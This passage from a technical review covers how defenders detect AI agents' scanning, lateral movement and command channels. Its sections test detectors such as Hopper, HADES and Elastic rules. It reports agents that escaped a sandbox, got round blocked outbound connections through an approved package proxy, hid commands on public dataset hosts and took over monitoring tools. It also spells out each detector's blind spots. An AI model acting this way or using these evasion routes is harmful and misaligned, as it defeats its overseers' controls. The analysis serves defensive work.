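All of those records covered connections arriving from the internet, and the probabilities are different for east-west traffic. At the larger laboratory, only about 4% of addresses had an active machine, so a scanner's guess usually failed. An office subnet may be nearly full, and its machines may all run the same services, so more guesses would succeed. If a scanner's chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected number of contacts needed to detect it rises from 5.4 to 11.8. Firewalls between departments have the opposite effect because they make more of a scanner's guesses fail.

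Harmless sources fail to connect more often on networks where machines come and go, for example when a laptop is asleep or an old shortcut points to a removed server. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) reconsiders the method for such networks. A defender should estimate both probabilities from local traffic before relying on 0.8 and 0.2.

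The test also needs restarting. In the 2004 simulation, a source judged harmless was not checked again, which was reasonable for records that covered a day. But a laptop stays on the network for years, so four successful connections on its first morning shouldn't permanently exempt it from further checks.

Other work considered how quickly a host made new contacts as well as whether they succeeded. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) describes a sequential test based on the rate at which a host opens connections to new destinations. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combines the failure test with a limit on new connections. Such methods were urgent because worms could infect most vulnerable machines on the internet within minutes. Speed is a less dependable sign of an agent, which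 may run a fast scanner once and then spend an hour on what it found.

A server can accept a connection and then refuse the login. If an agent tries a stolen password on 30 servers and all of them refuse it, a network sensor records 30 answered connections. The sequential test would count these as successes and class the agent's host as harmless after the fourth. Authentication logs would show 30 failures. The same test can be run on those logs, but it needs new probabilities for how often harmless and hostile first logins succeed.

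### Contacts spread over many containers

Jung and colleagues treated each address as a separate source and did not try to detect scans split among several sources. This is a large gap in a modern data centre, where one job may run in dozens of containers that each last a few minutes.

Suppose one job runs in 40 containers, and each container makes three first contacts that fail before it disappears. Each container ends with a ratio of 64, which is below the threshold, and no address has a fan-out above three. If all 40 containers used the same credential and tried different hosts, that credential was used in 120 failed first contacts. A test that tracked the credential would have raised an alarm at the fourth failure.

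Defenders should therefore count destinations for each credential and each workload (the job or service that started the containers), as well as for each source address. A combined count should include each destination only once. Otherwise, 40 harmless containers with the same outdated address in their settings would look like 40 failures instead of one mistake.

Flow records alone don't show which credential or workload made a connection. The defender has to match each address to the container that held it at the time of the connection, because a cluster may give the address to another container minutes later. Many containers can also share one outward-facing address and look like a single very busy machine.

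When many workloads share one credential, as OpenAI's did until early July, a count of internal hosts contacted per credential can show that something is exploring, but not which workload to stop.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some support for tracking credential use. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff ran agents in a staging copy of the institute's cloud platform, with the same monitoring as the live system. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced product, which combined scans of the cloud environment with a sensor on each host, flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and some unexpected traffic.

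Attempts to assume a credential appear in identity and audit logs even when an agent contacts few hosts. But the exercise covered one environment for two weeks, and AISI does not report how many of the agents' actions the better product caught.

### An agent that already has the addresses

An agent can often learn what exists on a network by reading instead of scanning. Configuration files name databases, an administrator's command history names servers, and an inventory lists everything. Hugging Face's intruders obtained a list of about 54 clusters from a single access tool. Language models are good at picking useful details out of text, so this limit of scan detection may matter more for agents than it did for worms.

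Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Incalmo*, a system in which a language model plans an attack on a test network and ordinary programs carry out each task. One test network imitates the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The model first ordered a scan of the outer network, which found two vulnerable web servers. On the second server, the system found SSH credentials in plain text. It used them to reach the databases and took data from all 48.

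A failure test can catch a scan like the one at the start, but it may miss the later moves. If the first four database connections succeed, the ratio falls to 1/256 and the test classes the web server as harmless. A plain count would flag the server if the connections to all 48 databases fell within one window, because 48 exceeds any of the old fixed thresholds. A defender who keeps only the failure test would lose that alert.

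An agent with partly outdated information falls somewhere in between. If half of its first contacts succeed, the test has an even chance of flagging it and takes an average of 16 contacts to decide. If the agent wants only one database and has a working password for it, its fan-out is one. No threshold on the number of hosts can detect that move, so defenders have to examine the path of the login instead.

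### How widely agents probed in controlled tests

Agents routinely scanned networks in the tests that describe their methods. Incalmo has a built-in scanning task, and the model can write a loop that scans one network after another. The system captured at least one important target in 37 of 40 test networks, each with 22 to 50 hosts. It could contact at most a few dozen hosts in networks of that size, so the results don't show how far it would have spread in a company with thousands of machines.

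Singer and colleagues also examined agents that issued shell commands directly. For the best of these, between 47% and 90% of commands were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. Some were attempts to guess SSH passwords or exploit services that weren't vulnerable. This apparently noisy behaviour doesn't necessarily produce high fan-out, because a thousand password guesses against one server count as one first contact.

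The researchers measured whether attacks succeeded, how many targets they captured and how reliably. They did not count contacts or alerts, and they state that Incalmo's design doesn't account for a defender's ability to detect or block attacks.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents, including the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, searched a live university network of about 8,000 hosts for vulnerabilities. All ten professionals began by scanning the network. ARTEMIS followed the same broad cycle of scanning, choosing a target and probing it, so a network-wide scan would not have distinguished it from the professionals.

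ARTEMIS and the human testers differed more in what they did after scanning. Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS started a sub-agent to probe it in the background. It ran an average of 2.82 sub-agents at once, with a peak of eight. The best human testers were more likely to stay with a vulnerable machine and use it to get further into the network. An agent like ARTEMIS might therefore contact several unrelated hosts at the same time while a person works through one, although a person can also leave several scans running.

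Existing agents such as Codex found little more than a scanner does. Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance and reported nothing, despite its good record on small networks. How an agent explores evidently depends on both the model and the software around it.

The university's defences flagged some of the testers' activity, but IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The paper doesn't use those flags to compare people with agents, and its scoring rewards the difficulty and severity of the vulnerabilities found, with no credit for avoiding detection.

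AISI's network simulations also don't settle whether contact with many internal hosts reveals an agent. *The Last Ones* is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Each step is a stage of the attack, not a contact with a new host, so fan-out can't be calculated from these figures. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, so even a complete log of the model's connections would only show how it behaves when triggering an alert has no consequences.

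In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent against test networks with and without defending agents, which could watch for intrusions and secure the machines during the attack. With the most effective defence, the share of targets the attacker captured fell from 100% to zero on networks of 6 and 30 hosts. In a separate enterprise simulation, defenders cut the number of compromised hosts by 45% and slowed the attack by a factor of three.

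The defenders also closed vulnerabilities, which can stop an attack that nobody has noticed, so these results can't be credited to detecting scanning. In one run, a smaller defending model spotted the attacker ten times faster than the larger one but failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker still took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender. The outcome measures were captured targets and compromised hosts, not the number of machines the attacker probed.

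Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that assessments of such agents probably need active defenders, and note that assessments with defenders are much more complex and expensive to build. A useful measurement of fan-out could be cheaper. It would record how many new hosts an agent contacts each hour and how many of those contacts fail, then compare both figures with a human tester's on the same task. None of these studies set out to measure this. The university test came closest, with people and agents working from the same kind of machine on the same network while IT staff monitored the logs.

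## How can an unusual internal path be told from ordinary traffic?

A defender is more likely to notice a login with a stolen password by linking it to the logins that came before. The defender can then check who started the chain of logins and whether that person could have reached the last machine with their own account. Rarity alone is a poor guide because people in a large company often make unusual but harmless logins.

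### Logins as a graph

Researchers usually represent internal traffic as a graph. Each machine is a node, and each login or connection is an edge from the machine that opened it to the machine that received it. A path is a series of edges, each starting where the previous one ended. Lateral movement then appears as a rare edge or path.

Larroche describes three ways to handle time in such a graph. The first merges a whole period into one static graph. The second builds a separate graph for each window of time, such as an hour, and the third keeps the exact time of every login. Merging takes less computation but loses the order of events, which matters because a login from server B to server C can't be part of an intruder's path if it happened before the intruder reached B.

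Many detectors learn from a period of harmless activity which edges to expect, then flag the improbable ones. *CyberGFM* (King, Trindade and colleagues, 2026) does this with the kind of neural network that underlies language models. It follows random routes through the graph, treats each as a sentence, hides some of the machine names and trains the network to fill them in. The trained network can estimate how likely a login's destination is, given the route that led to it.

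Harmless logins along rare edges are the main difficulty. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) studied 15 months of logins at Dropbox. Flagging every edge that had not occurred in recent history would have produced over 24,000 alerts, or more than 1,600 a month. People made such logins when they were on call for their team, returned from a long holiday or used a service that was unusual for their role.

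A dangerous path can also consist entirely of familiar edges. In one of the attacks that Ho and colleagues simulated, the intruder starts on the laptop of an employee, Alice, and makes two logins:

| Login | Account used | Days with the same login in the previous 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's laptop to server Y | Alice | 4 |
| Server Y to a management server | Bob, an administrator | 3 |

Neither login is new, since Alice sometimes uses server Y and Bob sometimes goes from Y to the management server. But an intruder who started on Alice's laptop has now switched to Bob's account and reached a powerful machine that Alice had not used. The intruder could do this because server Y still held Bob's credentials from a login earlier that week.

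A detector that evaluates each login separately can catch this attack only by alerting on every login about as common as the attack's. SAL, the best earlier system that Ho and colleagues tested, would have raised over 14,000 alerts in 13 months to catch it. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Movement Detection via Time-aware Subgraph Classification on Authentication Logs*, make a similar objection to detectors that classify single edges. Their system evaluates each login together with the users, machines and processes around it.

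### How Hopper rebuilds and scores a path

An authentication log doesn't record which earlier login led to a later one, so Hopper works backwards. For the login from server Y to the management server, it finds every login that arrived at Y in the previous 24 hours. It then does the same for each of those logins, and so on. The limit is 24 hours because Dropbox makes users log in again after that.

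Hopper next infers who started each path. If the path begins on a laptop, Hopper attributes it to the laptop's owner, whatever account the first login used. If it begins on a server, Hopper has to rely on the account name.

Hopper then looks for a path that both switches to credentials that don't belong to the person who started it and reaches at least one machine that person can't access with their own account. Login records don't list permissions, so Hopper checks whether the person has accessed the machine recently, for example in the past 30 days.

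Hopper checks who else has used server Y to judge how clear the switch is. If only Alice logged in to it during the previous 24 hours, the later login as Bob is a clear switch. Hopper then raises an alert if Alice has no history with the destination. If Bob also logged in to Y in that period, he may have continued his own work, so Hopper treats the path as unclear.

Unclear paths get a score based on three counts from the historical records:

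- the number of days on which the rarest login before the switch occurred
- the number of days on which the rarest login from the switch onwards occurred
- the number of days on which any path connected the first machine to the last

For each count, Hopper calculates the share of past paths that had a higher value, then multiplies the three shares. A path that is rarer than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths on the three counts scores 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. If a past login has four possible histories, each counts as a quarter of a path, so that busy servers don't dominate the comparison.

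The alert threshold depends on how many alerts analysts have time to read. If they can read five a day, Hopper keeps a list of the 150 most suspicious unclear paths from the past 30 days and raises an alert when a new path scores at least as high as the lowest score on the list.

### What Hopper found at Dropbox

The data contained 784 million successful logins between 2,327 machines. Most of these logins did not give anyone useful access. For example, Windows records a login when a user prints a document. About 30 automated connections also accounted for over 16 million entries. After the researchers removed such records, 3.5 million logins remained, with a median of 4,098 a day.

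Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in this period. The test therefore used one attack by the company's red team, security staff who imitate intruders, and 326 simulated attacks that the researchers added to the logs. Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%. Over 396 days it raised 3,560 false alarms, just under nine a day. SAL raised 27,927 false alarms while detecting the same number of attacks. Hopper ranked the red team's path as the most suspicious that day and the 45th most suspicious that month.

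Wrong records of a machine's type or owner caused nine of the 18 misses. In the other nine, the attack used only logins that legitimate users had made on at least three earlier days.

Hopper's 94.5% detection rate depends on how the researchers built the attacks. Their simulated intruders collected other people's credentials as they moved, and in one of the three main scenarios they kept going until they reached a machine that the first victim couldn't access. Many of the attacks were therefore built to have the two properties Hopper looks for. The rate measures how well Hopper finds such paths in imperfect logs, not how often real intruders take them. In an organisation that gives most staff wide access, an intruder may never need a second account. Ho and colleagues think such an organisation would gain more from tightening its permissions than from any detector.

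Of the 2,216 false alarms that came from clear switches, 41.5% were administrators' scripts setting up laptops for new owners. About 10% were laptops that reached a service through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Sanctioned agents often work the same way, so they could trigger the same alert.

Shared machines also make paths harder to trace. Several administrators at Dropbox used the same gateway servers, and Hopper often couldn't identify whose session had led to an outgoing login. A server that runs an agent for many employees might have this problem on a larger scale. If 30 people log in to the server in a day and it then logs in to 40 other machines, each outgoing login could trace back to any of the 30 people. That makes 1,200 candidate paths, of which only 40 are real.

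Hopper's exceptions would also need to change. It ignores automated routes that the security team has approved, so it would miss a hijacked agent that stayed on one. It also ignores single logins from machines less than a week old, which would include any single login from a container that lasts only minutes. As with fan-out, a defender could track the workload instead of the container, and give each service account access to as few machines as possible.

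### HADES

Liu, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *HADES*, criticise Hopper for inferring paths from logs that don't contain enough information to identify the true one. They also argue that Hopper's two assumptions about attackers, while intuitive, are not reliable enough without checking what happened on the machines.

Hopper's results support the first criticism, since errors in rebuilding paths contributed to over 49% of its false alarms on unclear paths. The evidence for the second criticism is weaker. Liu and colleagues cite the many false alarms from the first stage of their own system, but that stage looks for different irregularities, and they did not evaluate Hopper.

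HADES works on Windows networks that manage accounts through Microsoft's Active Directory. In a normal login there, the user's machine asks a central server, the domain controller, for a general ticket, exchanges it for a ticket to one service, and presents that second ticket to the service. The first stage of HADES searches the authentication logs for sequences with a missing step. A request for a service ticket with no earlier request for a general one may mean that somebody stole or forged the general ticket, or that the machine had saved a valid one from earlier.

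The second stage investigates each suspicion with records from the machines. Windows gives every logon session an identifier and attaches it to the activity in that session. HADES uses these identifiers to find the session that a login came from, then the session behind that one, until it reaches the start of the chain. This removes much of the guesswork in Hopper's method. In one test, the real attack chain had four links. Linking machines whenever they exchanged traffic would have given a mail server 7,364 links to other machines after a day, and linking them on every login would have given it 479.

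HADES then scores each move between machines in the chain by the tactics used, such as exploring the network or stealing credentials. A tactic used *f* times in total, with *v* different techniques, adds (*f* × *v*)<sup>*w*</sup> to the move's score, where the weight *w* is higher for credential theft. With invented weights of 1 for exploration and 2 for theft, six exploratory commands of three kinds add 18, and two thefts of two kinds add 16, for a total of 34. HADES doubles this score if the move involved a domain administrator's credentials and multiplies it by a factor for the severity of the attack type. It then adds up the scores for all the moves in the chain.

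Liu and colleagues re-enacted three attacks from published plans, on networks with three or four target machines. The detector's first stage caught all three but raised 282 false alarms, which the second stage reduced to four. However, the researchers set the second stage's threshold at the real attack's score, which guaranteed detection. A defender has to choose a threshold without knowing that score. The best public rule collection in the comparison also caught all three attacks but raised 1,567 false alarms, while a commercial product raised no false alarms but missed two attacks.

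HADES needs detailed logs from every machine. It tracks only machines that belong to the Active Directory domain, so it can't track employees' own devices.

### The 2026 retest of graph detectors

Researchers have reported excellent results for other graph detectors on public data. In July 2026, Larroche, of France's national cybersecurity agency, showed that much of this success came from how those researchers had prepared the data.

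The study uses two datasets. LANL covers 58 days on the real network of Los Alamos National Laboratory, including a red-team exercise, and OpTC comes from DARPA's simulated network. On LANL, the developers of one detector had removed a random selection of the accounts that the red team never used, along with any false alarms those accounts would have caused. Defenders can't do this because they don't know in advance which accounts an intruder has taken. Other developers kept only logins that used NTLM, an older Windows protocol. The red team happened to use NTLM, so this filter removed harmless logins and no attacks.

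OpTC has no labels on individual events, so researchers had to decide which ones were malicious. Two earlier teams counted every connection from a compromised machine as an attack, including the machine's normal traffic. That method gives about 25,000 malicious connections. Larroche checked the logs by hand and found 1,359, of which 249 belonged to lateral movement.

The study then reran three widely cited detectors, Pikachu, Euler and Argus, using all remote logins for LANL and the corrected labels for OpTC. It scored them by AUC and average precision. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious event above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Average precision is the share of alerts that are true, averaged over thresholds that catch progressively more of the attacks. Each pair in the table gives the originally reported percentage, then the new one.

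| Test | Pikachu | Euler | Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANL, AUC | 94 → 78.3 | 99.1 → 98.0 | 99.8 → 98.4 |
| LANL, average precision | not reported → 0.00 | 5.23 → 0.02 | 32.27 → 0.09 |
| OpTC, all malicious activity, AUC | 99 → 86.0 | 88.8 → 84.3 | 99.7 → 79.8 |
| OpTC, all malicious activity, average precision | not reported → 0.52 | 8.8 → 0.51 | 80.74 → 3.36 |
| OpTC, lateral movement only, AUC (new test) | 50.7 | 52.9 | 43.2 |

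On LANL the ranking didn't change, but average precision fell sharply. Argus fell to 0.09%, which corresponds to roughly one true alert in 1,100, even though its AUC is still above 98%. The test contained only 702 malicious events among 370 million, so a detector can rank nearly all harmless events correctly and still produce far more false alarms than true alerts.

On OpTC, Argus lost its lead in AUC, and Euler rose from a distant last place to about level with Pikachu. Argus still had the highest average precision for malicious activity in general. For lateral movement alone, all three performed about as well as guessing, or worse. Larroche finds this unsurprising, because other malicious activity such as scanning is noisier and easier to detect.

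These measures count events, but a defender needs to notice an intrusion only once. Almost all the malicious logins in LANL came from one machine in one exercise, so a detector that caught half of them would have caught the intrusion. This lack of variety also makes the dataset a poor basis for training a detector on known attacks. In *Lateral Movement Detection Using User Behavioral Analysis*, Kushwaha, Nandakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on 485 of the red team's logins and tested it on 89 others. No user's logins appeared in both sets, so the test covered new users but not a new intruder. Larroche argues that results from this kind of training are unrealistic.

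The new figures should replace the published ones for Pikachu, Euler and Argus. Larroche did not retest Hopper, so its result of 309 of 327 still stands, but it comes from one company whose data outsiders can't check. HADES's figures stand only as a small laboratory result. King and colleagues report an average precision of 0.76 on LANL (76 on the table's scale), more than twice the previous best. That result also needs a retest with every remote login included. LANL remains influential. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) calls it "the definitive proving ground for lateral movement research", although Los Alamos released it in 2015, long before companies ran AI agents.

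### Movement that adds no edge

An agent can also reach new data without any new connection between machines. Suppose a company gives its customer-support agent one tool that searches help articles and another that looks up customer records, both on the same MCP server. An attacker plants instructions in a support ticket, and the agent starts reading the records of customers who never asked for help. The agent still contacts the same server, which still contacts the same database, so a graph of machines looks the same as before.

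Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Lateral Movement in Kubernetes*, separates a connection to a new service from two other kinds of movement. In one, the agent changes the credential or role it uses. In the other, it reaches a new target through a permitted tool or through another agent. The article gives no test results, and its publisher, ARMO, sells a product for this purpose. The distinction is still a useful guide to which log a defender needs:

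| Movement | What network records show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted tool reads data outside the agent's task | The usual connection to the tool's server | Tool-call log; the database's own log |
| The agent takes on a new cloud role | The usual connection to the cloud provider | The provider's audit log |
| A Kubernetes credential lists other parts of the cluster or reads secrets | The usual connection to the control interface | Kubernetes audit log |
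| The agent passes a request to another agent | The usual connection between the two | Logs of both agents |

The two checks that Hopper applies to logins also make sense for these logs, if the graph's nodes are accounts, roles and data stores instead of machines. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents used a worker's token to read a secret, and the secret gave them access to clusters beyond the worker's own. They had switched credentials and then gained access that the first identity lacked. Ho and colleagues tested Hopper only on logins between machines, so its false alarm rate on cloud or Kubernetes logs is unknown.

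Sanctioned agents would probably cause many of those alarms, because their access changes whenever engineers give them a new tool. Ben Naim suggests comparing each change with the record of software releases. If an agent first uses a role just after a release, that release probably added the role. Ben Naim rates a first use with no matching release or configuration change as one of the most reliable signs of an agent's lateral movement.

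All of this depends on knowing which agent acted, and shared credentials are a problem here too. A database, for example, may record only the tool server's account for each request. One remedy is to give each agent its own identity and attach a task number to every tool call, including calls that one agent makes for another. An investigator could then follow a request from the support ticket to the customer record.

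### Tests with agents as the intruders

Hopper assumes an attacker who makes each login by hand, and it excludes malware that spreads by itself. HADES was tested on re-enactments of attacks by human groups, and red teams carried out the attacks in the LANL and OpTC datasets. An AI agent is probably more like Hopper's human attacker than like a worm, because it also looks for credentials and decides where to use them. But no one appears to have published a test of any of these detectors on an agent's logins.

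An agent's speed might make its paths harder to interpret, because a path is unclear when someone uses a stolen credential soon after its owner logged in to the same server. Hopper still detected 171 of the 180 attacks with unclear paths in its test, so this isn't necessarily a serious weakness.

The experiments closest to this question put AI attackers against AI defenders. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) had agents imitate five known hacking groups on two test networks, one enterprise and one military. The defending agents could use standard monitoring software, including Velociraptor, which lets security staff inspect and control many machines from one server. The attackers compromised between 2 and 12 hosts in each of the ten enterprise runs. All ten military runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

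In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attackers took over Velociraptor and used it as their command-and-control channel. This is another way to move without adding an edge, because the machines Velociraptor controls already communicate with its server and an intruder's commands can travel over those connections. A login graph might show only the intruder's access to the server, so a defender would need Velociraptor's own record of who ran which command on which machine.

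An attacking agent did much the same in earlier experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. It used Velociraptor to install SSH keys on two more machines, including the server that collected the security logs. The defending agent had changed passwords during the attack, but the attacker read the new ones in the logs. Logins with those passwords would have looked valid, so the access to the log server was the more suspicious event. A graph detector could give extra weight to any path that ends at such a machine.

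## What does a first contact with an outside destination show?

A first contact with an outside destination shows that a machine has done something new. This is good evidence of a problem on a server that contacts the same few addresses every day, but much weaker evidence on a developer's laptop, where people and approved agents often reach new sites. An intruder who works through services the organisation already uses may never contact a new destination.

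### Choosing the baseline

A first-seen detector compares each destination in the latest records with the destinations from an earlier period, the baseline. Elastic's *New terms rules* describes one such detector, which can check a single field, such as the domain, or a combination of up to three, such as the host, user and domain. The sample rules use baselines of 14 and 30 days. Elastic warns that with a baseline of a week or less, the detector may flag combinations that are infrequent but ordinary.

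Suppose an accounting program contacts a tax service every 30 days. A seven-day baseline produces an alert each time, while a 45-day baseline produces one only the first time. But the longer baseline can also suppress useful alerts. If an analyst dismisses the alert for an intruder's domain and the intruder uses that domain again three weeks later, only the seven-day baseline produces a second alert.

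The defender also has to decide whose history determines whether a contact is the first. The table compares four choices on three invented events, assuming that all the laptops have the same role.

| Novelty judged for | A new program on 200 laptops contacts its vendor | A server contacts a paste site that a developer used yesterday | A script on a laptop contacts a site that the laptop's browser visited yesterday |
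|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organisation | 1 alert | No alert | No alert |
| Role | 1 alert | Alert | No alert |
| Host | 200 alerts | Alert | No alert |
| Host and process together | 200 alerts | Alert | Alert |

For servers, the best compromise is often to check whether a destination is new to all servers with the same role. As with fan-out thresholds, defenders can then compare a new machine with its group's history, which is essential for containers that last only a few minutes. Checking whether the destination is also new to the process that made the connection is more useful on laptops, but it requires EDR. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how malware communicates with its operators, recommends separate baselines for different devices, services and lengths of time.

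The meaning of a first contact also depends on how much of the destination's name the detector compares. Cloud providers often give each customer a name under a shared domain. A detector that compares full names treats every new customer's site as new, along with every new server in a content-delivery network. If it compares only the shared domain, it can't distinguish an intruder's site from thousands of legitimate ones.

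### Adding age and rarity

Most new destinations are harmless, so defenders usually also consider other facts about the domain, such as its age and rarity. Intruders often register a domain shortly before using it, whereas a supplier's site has usually existed for years. Rarity is the share of the organisation's hosts that have contacted the domain. If three of 2,000 hosts contacted it in the past month, its rarity is 0.15%.

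A separate Elastic rule, *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain*, flags AI programs that contact domains with endings malware often uses. All of these checks work best against domains that an intruder has registered. They don't help with a public dataset host, which is old, popular and reputable.

### Elastic's rule for AI programs

Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) applies first-seen detection to AI programs on Apple computers. It uses EDR records and works in four steps:

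1. It collects recent connection attempts by 38 named processes, including Claude, Codex, Cursor and Ollama, a program that runs models locally.
2. It drops connections that have no domain name in the record.
3. It drops connections to a list of just over 100 permitted domains and domain patterns.
4. It raises an alert if a remaining domain did not appear in the previous seven days.

Elastic rates the alert as medium severity, with a risk score of 47. It also labels the rule's noise as medium but does not publish a measured alert rate.

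The rule treats a destination as new only if no host or process on the network has contacted its domain before. If one developer's assistant reads a documentation site on Monday, a hijacked assistant on another developer's laptop can send data to that site on Thursday without triggering an alert. Adding the host to the comparison would close this gap, but it would also produce one alert for every laptop whose assistant reads the site.

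The rule's list of 38 process names causes both false alarms and missed detections. It includes yarn, pnpm and npx, which JavaScript developers use to install and run packages whether or not they use AI. The list also leaves out curl, Python and the command shell. When an agent runs curl to download a file, the record normally shows curl as the process that made the connection, so the rule doesn't match it. To catch such downloads, a defender would also have to search for processes that an AI program started.

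Elastic lists four likely causes of false alarms:

- AI vendors move their services to new domains.
- Package managers contact registries to install what an MCP server needs.
- Approved MCP servers and plugins contact their own services.
- Developers try out new AI tools.

The list of permitted domains has grown to deal with such traffic. An earlier version of the rule lacked more than 30 of the current entries, including arxiv.org, gitlab.com and every site under github.io. Each addition removes false alarms but also gives an intruder another domain the rule won't flag, and anyone can publish a page under github.io. The list also includes huggingface.co, so the rule would not flag an agent that took its commands from a public Hugging Face dataset.

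More specific exceptions would do less damage. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of noisy detection rules, describes a rule that matched how a program identified itself in web requests. A harmless program that identified itself the same way set off an alert with every request. The study suggests making an exception based on some other feature of the harmless program, or limiting alerts to one per client within a set time. For Elastic's rule, an exception could name both the process and the domain, so that a package manager could reach a registry without an alert but a chat program could not. Limiting alerts per laptop would help when an agent reads 20 new sites in one session, since an analyst could review them together.

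### Measuring a beacon

An intruder's program may keep contacting the same address for weeks after the address has stopped being new. If it checks for commands at regular intervals, the timing of its connections may still reveal it. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) measures this regularity from flow records by calculating the average and standard deviation of the gaps between the starts of successive connections. A low standard deviation means the gaps are typically close to the average, so the connections are regular.

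Two laptops might each make nine connections over eight minutes. One laptop runs a program that polls about every 60 seconds, and a person is browsing on the other.

| | Gaps between connections, in seconds | Average | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 59, 61, 60, 58, 62, 60, 61, 59 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Person | 2, 3, 1, 40, 5, 300, 4, 125 | 60 | 99 | 1.65 |

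Both laptops made the same number of connections in the same time, so counting connections can't distinguish them. The last column shows the spread divided by the average, so a defender can apply the same threshold to programs that poll every five seconds and programs that poll every hour.

In real records, a single interruption can distort the ratio. If the first laptop sleeps for an hour, the program's gaps include one of 3,600 seconds, and the ratio jumps from 0.02 to about 2.5, higher than the person's. A measure based on medians avoids this problem because the median gap is still 60 seconds and the median distance from it is one second.

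Several programs polling the same site also distort the calculation. HiddenLayer found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had four processes running at once on one host, each using a different public repository. Suppose four such processes each polled once a minute, starting at 0, 5, 20 and 45 seconds past the minute. The gaps in their combined traffic would repeat as 5, 15, 25 and 15 seconds, with a ratio of 0.47, and would look much less regular than those of any one process alone.

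*Machine Learning-Based Early Detection of IoT Botnets Using Network-Edge Traffic* (2020) uses autocorrelation, which can handle this case. It compares a series of connection counts with a copy of itself shifted in time. The four processes would produce strong matches at shifts of 60, 120 and 180 seconds. If the matches are evenly spaced, the detector treats the traffic as periodic. The paper's system runs this test only after another classifier has flagged the traffic as malicious, so that harmless traffic doesn't raise an alarm just because it is regular.

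When there are no new commands, polls tend to exchange about the same amount of data, so *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* also measures how much the number of packets varies across connections. Flow records don't show individual polls sent through one open connection, but a proxy that logs each request would.

### Harmless programs that poll

Plenty of harmless software contacts servers just as regularly. Mail and calendar programs check for new items, and file-sharing programs check for changes. Computers request the correct time from time servers, often every 64 to 1,024 seconds. Dashboards left open in a browser refresh themselves. Security software is also a common source of regular traffic, because EDR sensors report to their vendor's servers to show that they are still running.

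The hardest case is probably a build runner, a program that fetches its next job from a code host, runs the commands in it and uploads the results. The script on Hugging Face's workers did much the same with a public dataset. A defender can't tell the two apart by timing alone, and would need to know whether the machine is supposed to be a build runner and which account its jobs come from.

A regular beacon also gives little evidence of whether an AI agent is involved. Polling every five seconds suggests a script, which an agent, a person or another program could have installed.

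### Commands and stolen data on public services

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described the attackers' C2 as "self-migrating" and based on public services. A first-seen detector normally works well against a moving channel because each move produces a new destination, but there may be no new domain if the channel moves between popular services or between accounts on one service. Elastic reaches a similar conclusion in its analysis of the attack, noting that such channels rarely leave one stable domain.

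The domain alone is therefore too coarse a measure, because a request for a known model and a request for an intruder's command file can both go to huggingface.co. A defender whose web proxy decrypts traffic can see full addresses and look for the first use of a repository or account instead. This would work on a server that uses six repositories, but on a developer's laptop it would flag every new project that a coding agent downloads.

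Different services leave different evidence:

| Service | Ordinary use | What a defender can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | Developers download and upload source code | An account or repository that no one in the company uses |
| Dataset host | Machine-learning jobs download data and models | Uploads from a machine that normally only downloads |
| Paste site | People share logs and short texts | Any contact from a production server |
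| Webhook collector | Developers inspect the data that a program sends | Any contact from a production server |
| Tunnel service | Developers show colleagues a site running on their laptop | A long connection from a machine that has no site to share |

A simple rule based on a server's role is often enough for paste sites, webhook collectors and tunnels, because few production servers need them. Code and dataset hosts are harder to restrict because many servers contact them for ordinary work.

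### The package proxy as a way out

First-seen detection fails on a machine whose only way out is an approved proxy, because the proxy is never a new destination. OpenAI's sandboxes had one approved way out, a proxy called Artifactory. On July 9, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI reports that its outbound controls blocked the connection and that the agent then got out through Artifactory.

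That refusal, like the requests that Artifactory rejected on July 6, could have served as a warning. A defender can raise an alert on any direct connection attempt from a machine that is supposed to use only the proxy.

The proxy's outbound requests need their own baseline. OpenAI's chronology includes a June 4 request through Artifactory to a public web relay, a service that fetches other sites for its users. When a request goes through a relay, even the proxy's log may not show where the data came from. The agents later had a screenshot service load pages that fetched data from elsewhere, and the results came back through Artifactory as images.

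A list of permitted registries would miss some misuse, because anyone can publish to many of them. From July 9, agents stored container images in an account on an outside platform that OpenAI doesn't name, then had Artifactory fetch one and save it under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute. If a proxy already fetches legitimate images from that platform, the domain looks normal and only the repository name is unusual.

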